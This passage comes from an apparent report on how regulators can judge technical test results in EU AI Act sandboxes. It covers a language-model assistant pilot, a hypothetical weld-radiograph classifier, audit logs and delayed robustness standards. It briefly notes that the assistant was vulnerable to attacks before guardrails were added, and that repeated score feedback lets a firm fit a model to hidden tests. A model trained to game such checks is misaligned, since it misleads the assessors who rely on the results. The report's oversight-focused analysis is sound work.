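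Ideally, the two tests would have been run together after each change, because strict guardrails can make a model refuse legitimate questions, and an impact assessment often has to cover misuse of personal data. The paper does not report whether the assistant completed its normal task as well after the repair as before. Even a complete assessment could omit an important privacy risk, so somebody with legal knowledge would also have to judge the content.

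According to Buscemi and colleagues, technical, legal and subject experts in the pilot interpreted the same data differently, and the legal experts had to assess the remaining risk. The software included their interpretation and the successive results in a report, which EUSAIR attached to the official exit report. Later readers can therefore learn that the first version was vulnerable, which would be easy to omit from a report about the final product.

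However, the tester ran both tests outside the part of the software that would normally execute them, and then imported the results. The pilot generated no audit log, so the exit report lacks a tamper-evident record from the software showing that the reported results match the original runs. This does not suggest that anyone changed the results.

### Methods used and methods missing

The trials used mostly different methods. Collins and EASA had proofs but published no failure rate for the estimator in service. The nuclear regulators considered the whole system most carefully but did not test the components. The European pilot tested a component without guaranteeing its behaviour. No project reports a randomized-smoothing certificate or a reachability analysis of a complete system. A small component with numerical inputs, like the cart's speed controller, would be good for trying several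 of the methods together.

| Method | Bearing network (ForMuLA and Kirov and colleagues) | Nuclear sandbox, 2023 | Nuclear sandbox, 2025–26 | EUSAIR assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for a set of inputs | Run | – | – | – |
| Randomized smoothing | – | – | – | – |
| Performance or failure-rate test | Statistical checks of data quality | Discussed; no numerical claim for the component | Targets discussed; about 80% detection cited for waste items | Task test run; no scores published |
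| Search for failures | Run by simulation | – | Attacks discussed as a security risk | Benchmark run before and after repair; no scores published |
| Reachability analysis of the whole system | – | – | – | – |
| Runtime monitor or other protection | – | Discussed | Discussed | Guardrails added |
| Assurance case | – | Mock case | Mock case | – |

*A dash means that the publications cited here report no use of the method.*

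## How to judge whether a sandbox result is credible

An assessor has to look at the claim, the evidence for it and the decision that will rest on it, because the same result can be strong enough for one decision and too weak for another. The European pilot, for example, produced good enough evidence for keeping the guardrails on the language-model assistant. It is poor evidence for letting the assistant handle confidential files without supervision, because nobody has published how many attacks still succeed.

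In a hypothetical case, a firm has trained a classifier to flag defects in radiographs of pipe welds and is testing it in a sandbox with a pipe factory. A radiographer currently reads every radiograph. If the factory uses the classifier as a second reader, a missed defect does little harm because the radiographer still reads every radiograph. The factory would save much more time if nobody had to read the radiographs that the classifier clears, but a missed defect would then stay in the pipe. The firm wants evidence for this more demanding use.

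### What the plan should fix before testing

The sandbox plan should state the claim and its limit before anyone runs a test. Suppose the factory can tolerate a miss rate of 1% of defective welds. If the classifier misses 4 of 299 defective welds, the data support only an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. A firm that had not committed to a limit could truthfully report that bound, and a reader might not notice that the factory needed 1%.

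The plan also has to define a scope that an assessor can check, such as "steel 5 to 20 mm thick, this factory's two X-ray machines, cracks at least 2 mm long". If the plan leaves out the minimum crack length, the firm can decide after the test whether a missed 1 mm crack counts as a failure.

A provider that chooses its own tests can leave out the ones it expects to fail, and every result in the report will still be accurate. Buscemi and colleagues admit "an evident conflict of interest" wherever the provider drives or influences the selection. In the projects they have in mind, a technical tester selects the tests in consultation with the provider, and the authority can demand a minimum set. Their software logs the selection and includes it in the report, so that readers can see what was left out. They say that this reduces the conflict but doesn't resolve it, and they leave open whether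 the provider, the tester or the authority should make the final decision.

A published list of tests helps only readers who know which tests it should include. It would be better for the authority to choose some of the tests itself and reveal them only after the firm has handed over the final model. The firm should still propose tests, because it probably knows best where its classifier is weak. The exit report could also list the proposed tests that were rejected, with the reasons.

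### Checking the tests themselves

The authority can keep some labelled radiographs to itself, preferably from months or machines missing from the firm's data. The firm should learn only the total score and get few attempts. If it can submit 20 versions and see a score each time, it will gradually fit the classifier to the hidden images.

Planted faults can show whether a test campaign works. The authority has someone damage a copy of the classifier, for example by making it ignore the edge of the image, and gives it to the testers as an ordinary version. If the copy misses 5% of defective welds, a test on 299 of them will almost certainly expose it. If it passes, the campaign itself is faulty, perhaps because someone matched the results to the wrong files. The same test has a 95% chance of exposing a copy that misses 1% of defects but only a 59% chance of exposing one that misses 0.3%, which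 shows readers roughly how small a fault it can detect.

A second team can rerun the same software on the same radiographs, which catches copying errors and wrong versions. It can instead write new software and collect new radiographs, which takes far longer but can also reveal that the first team misunderstood the property or picked easy welds. An exit report that mentions "independent replication" should specify which the second team did.

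The numbers in the report have to add up. If the firm tried to prove a property for 299 images and reports 240 proofs, the reader needs to know how many of the other 59 are "violated" and how many are "unknown". The firm should also list the tests it started and abandoned.

Every result also needs an expiry condition. Retraining the classifier invalidates its earlier proofs, tests and searches. If the factory buys a new X-ray detector, a proof about the old radiographs remains true but may no longer be relevant, and the factory has to measure the miss rate again. If the firm changes only a monitor's threshold, it can usually keep results that concern only the classifier.

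### Eleven requirements for the testing software

Buscemi and colleagues list eleven requirements for software that supports technical testing in an AI sandbox. They derived the requirements from Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act, talks with authorities and European testing initiatives, and their own work in the pilot. The last column gives their view of their own software, the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator.

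| Requirement | What the software must do | State of the Configurator |
|---|---|---|
| Customisation | Let each project choose its tests, metrics and thresholds | In the design, not tried in the pilot |
| External tests | Combine tests from many sources and put their results into one format | Partly tried |
| Dashboards | Show the same results in a suitable form to officials, testers, lawyers and managers | Partly tried |
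| Open-source core | Let outsiders inspect the code | In the design, not tried |
| Plug-ins | Let others add tests without changing the core | In the design, not tried |
| Portability | Run entirely on the provider's premises if the data may not leave | In the design, not tried |
| Access control | Keep each party away from material it has no right to see | In the design, not tried |
| Automatic reports | Write reports for different readers from the same evidence | Partly tried |
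| Audit trail | Keep a tamper-evident log of data, code versions, settings and results | Partial, depends on the host |
| Shared data model | Store all results in one machine-readable form | Partial, depends on the host |
| Security | Protect models, test data and evidence from intruders | Partial, depends on the host |

Most of these requirements help an assessor a lot by making results easier to compare, share or read. But software can meet all eleven and still run a badly chosen test.

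The audit trail matters most for credibility. The Configurator's log uses a Merkle tree. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. If the authority records the root on the day of the test, it can recompute the root from the log a year later and compare the two to check whether anyone has altered the log.

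The log can't show that an entry was correct when it was recorded, or that the firm didn't rehearse the test ten times on another computer. If the firm alone keeps the root, it could rebuild the whole log, so the log would protect nobody. Buscemi and colleagues therefore list custody of the root and accurate clocks as conditions the host must meet. So far, the log covers only two parts of the software.

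A language model writes a profile of the AI system, and this profile guides the choice of tests. In internal use, the model sometimes got the sector wrong or left out groups of affected people, and nobody has measured how often. Users can and should correct the profile by hand. The catalogue contained ten tests at the time of writing, covering language-model safety and ordinary measures of performance such as classification and data drift. Buscemi and colleagues do not include formal verification in their list of the kinds of test, so a proof about weld radiographs would need a new plug-in. They also have not yet settled which authority, if any, should confirm that a test addresses the legal requirement its developer names.

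### An assurance case for the weld classifier

An assurance case sets out how the evidence supports a claim. AI Standards Hub's *Strategies and roadmaps* lists ISO/IEC 15026-2, an international standard that sets minimum requirements for the structure and contents of an assurance case. An assessor still has to judge the quality of the evidence.

Suppose the sandbox project has produced the following, all of it invented:

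- **Test.** The classifier flagged all 299 defective welds in a random sample of sharp radiographs. By the zero-failure formula, its miss rate on such radiographs is below 1% at 95% confidence. It also flagged 60 of 2,000 sound welds.
- **Proof.** For 240 of the 299 radiographs, a verifier proved that the flag survives every uniform brightness shift of up to 2%, the most that the X-ray machines drift between calibrations. On the other 59 it ran out of time.
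- **Search.** An adversarial search varied brightness, blur and tilt together. It removed the flag from 6 of the 299 radiographs, in each case with strong blur. It found planted failures on 290.
- **Monitor.** A separate program measures blur on a small test pattern in each radiograph and sends blurred ones to the radiographer. It caught 480 of 500 radiographs that the factory had blurred on purpose.

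The top claim is that the classifier, the monitor and the radiographer together let through fewer than 1% of the defective welds within the scope. Five smaller claims have to support it:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% is an acceptable limit | The factory's analysis of what a missed crack can lead to | Whether the analysis is right, which no test of the classifier can show |
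| On sharp radiographs, the classifier misses fewer than 1% of defects | Test | Whether later welds resemble the sample |
| Machine drift does not change this | Proof for 240 images, search for the other 59 | The 59 images without a proof |
| Blurred radiographs reach the radiographer | Monitor | Whether real blur looks like the blur in the trial |
| The factory runs the version that the firm tested | Matching fingerprints and outputs | Every later update |

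Only the test gives a failure rate for the defects that turn up in production. But if the factory took all 299 radiographs just after calibrating its machines, the test doesn't cover drift. The proof covers drift for 240 of them. For the other 59, the firm can only say that its search found no lost flag from brightness alone. The firm could have avoided much of this difficulty by collecting radiographs throughout the calibration cycle, so that the test covered ordinary drift.

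The search revealed a weakness that the test could not have shown, because the test used only sharp images. The six flags lost under strong blur show why the system needs the monitor, but they do not change the estimated miss rate, because the search does not measure how often such blur occurs. The 60 false alarms also matter, because the factory can use them to work out how much reading is left for the radiographer.

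### Why the percentages cannot be multiplied

A manager may want a single figure for the whole case, but multiplying the percentages from the four items would be meaningless because they measure different things. Only the 95% for the test is a confidence level. The others are shares of quite different sets of images: 80% of images proved, 97% of planted failures found and 96% of blurred radiographs caught. Multiplying all four gives 71%, and a fifth item at 98% would lower the product, so more good evidence would make the case look worse. Multiplying the shortfalls of 5%, 20%, 3% and 4% gives about 1 in 83,000, which someone might wrongly report as 99.999% confidence.

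Multiplying the failure rates of the classifier and the monitor can understate how many defects get past both. If the classifier misses 1% of defects and the monitor misses 4% of blurred radiographs, the product is 0.04%. But the monitor detects only blur, so it won't flag a sharp radiograph on which the classifier has missed a faint crack.

The assessor can add the two routes by which a defect gets through instead. Suppose the factory's logs show that 2% of its radiographs are blurred, for defective and sound welds alike. Assume the worst, namely that the classifier misses every defect on a blurred radiograph that the monitor lets pass. The monitor missed 20 of 500, so its true miss rate is below 6% at 95% confidence. The share of defective welds that get through is then at most

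0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 6% ≈ 1.1%

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The total therefore holds with at least 90% confidence, even if the two errors are related.

The classifier passed its test, but the system narrowly missed the 1% limit. If the plan had asked for 420 defective welds and the classifier had found them all, the firm could have stated each bound at 97.5% confidence, and the total would have been just under 1% with 95% confidence overall. The existing evidence would still be a good reason to use the classifier as a second reader.

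This sum assumes that the data are sound. The test, the proof and the search all use the same 299 radiographs. If the factory supplied only radiographs with large, obvious cracks, all three results look better than they should, and their agreement adds little evidence. An assessor should look first for assumptions that several pieces of evidence share.

### Standards that could supply the limits

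In the example, the factory set its own limit. A published standard could take over part of this work, but the European standards on robustness are late. According to a timeline from the Council of the EU, the deadline for delivering the AI Act standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026. In October 2025 the standards organisations adopted a measure to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. They planned to start on the next version of the standards as soon as the first was out, so an exit report should name the edition it relies on.

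The quality management standard, EN 18286, had appeared by July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still lists the standards on risk management, cybersecurity, conformity assessment and the evaluation of computer vision as under development. The computer vision standard could be useful for weld radiographs.

The planned standard on robustness has been pushed further back. Robustness used to share Part 2 of the planned EN 18229 series with accuracy, but Part 2 now covers transparency. Robustness is now Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN. DIN gives the same date for accuracy, now Part 4, and neither entry lists a draft. Work on both parts therefore started only sixteen months before the duties for Annex III systems are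 due to apply.

The change in numbering can mislead readers. DIN still lists the draft of Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes a document on transparency. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, also refers to Part 2 in its robustness guide, which offers non-binding recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. A firm that claims to have followed "prEN 18229-2" may therefore not have tested robustness.

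A firm worried about attacks may get help sooner from the draft cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282). It covers inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and according to its summary, it will provide objective criteria for judging technical solutions.

Even a finished Part 5 would probably not contain the 1% limit for pipe welds. Part 2 applies to all sectors, and a robustness standard of the same kind could hardly set one limit for welds, X-rays and job applications. It could describe how a firm should choose and justify a limit, which would help. Under the European Commission's December 2025 draft of the sandbox rules, authorities would also have published benchmarks and testing tools from their sandboxes if these were relevant and infringed no intellectual property. Later projects could then start from limits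 that earlier ones had tried.

Aviation is in a similar position. The development-process standard ED-324/ARP6983 was still unfinished when Kirov described it in 2026. It would specify what an applicant has to demonstrate about the data, the model and the final software. The tolerable failure rate comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, which sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. An applicant therefore already has a required failure rate but lacks an agreed way to show that a network meets it.

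### Using a result in another country

According to the recitals in Europalov, authorities should use common criteria and templates, and adapt the templates only where strictly necessary, to make mutual recognition of results possible. The recitals do not explain what an authority or notified body in another country has to accept.

An assessor can accept the test record from another sandbox without assuming that its conclusion holds locally. Suppose a Portuguese factory wants to use the weld classifier, which has an exit report from Finland. The Portuguese assessor can accept, without rerunning the test, that the classifier found all 299 defects in the Finnish sample. Whether it will do as well in Portugal depends on the local steel, welders and X-ray machines. A small local test could settle the most important doubt. If the classifier finds all of 59 defective Portuguese welds, its miss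 rate there is below 5% at 95% confidence. This bound is weaker than the Finnish one, but the test would expose a serious mismatch with about a fifth as many defective welds.

Results from sandboxes outside the AI Act have less to support them. The Brussels Times reports that the recommendation member states agreed in December sets only minimum elements for a shared framework and asks governments to keep the administrative burden low. An authority might save effort by not using a second team, but an assessor abroad would then have less reason to trust the result.

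### Can authorities do this work, and will they want to?

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, counts the limited capacity of national authorities among the main challenges. She notes that sandboxes for financial technology take a lot of staff time and help only a few firms. The German rehearsal included no technical testing because both of its medical-device projects were at an early stage and had no test data they could lawfully use, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*. It recommends checking for suitable data before admitting a project.

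An authority can do some checks without its own verification experts. A careful official can compare the results with the limit in the plan, add up the counts and match fingerprints in perhaps a day. Judging whether 2% is the right range for brightness takes someone who knows radiography. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, expect authorities to hire such people or contract independent evaluators when a sandbox includes technical tests. But if a few laboratories end up serving all of Europe, they may all miss the same problems.

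Authorities may also be tempted to be lenient, because member states hope that a sandbox will attract AI companies. Ahern warns that differences between countries could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", where firms choose the country whose approach suits them best. A notified body might read a lenient report critically and give it little weight, but most Annex III systems never go to a notified body, so a lenient report on one of them may go unchallenged.

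Common templates reduce differences in how sandboxes document their results. A stronger remedy would be to give several sandboxes the same component with the same planted faults and compare what they find, as testing laboratories do with identical samples to check each other. The Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate, are already supposed to evaluate the sandboxes and may have an independent body do so.

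Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The German report calls it key to success, and Ahern expects worries about it to keep some firms away. Without the model and the data, outsiders cannot repeat a test. A second team can still repeat it on the firm's premises under a duty of secrecy, which is one reason for the portability requirement. The authority can also keep the material for later assessors, since the Commission's draft would have required it to keep secure records of the systems tested. The firm could publish the claim, the method and the counts without revealing the model. The public would then have to trust the second team, which seems acceptable for a weld classifier.

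A supervised trial may not resemble ordinary use. The factory's best radiographer may take the pictures, and everyone knows that the authority is watching. A less obvious difference is that the radiographer reads every radiograph during the trial, so somebody usually notices when the classifier misses a defect. Once the factory stops reading the radiographs that the classifier clears, its logs will show no missed defects, however many there are.

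The factory can prevent this by mixing in radiographs with known defects, as suggested earlier for the nuclear operators. At ten a week, it would have 299 such radiographs after about seven months, taken from real production and without an audience. The plan could require the radiographer to go back to reading every radiograph as soon as the classifier misses a known defect.
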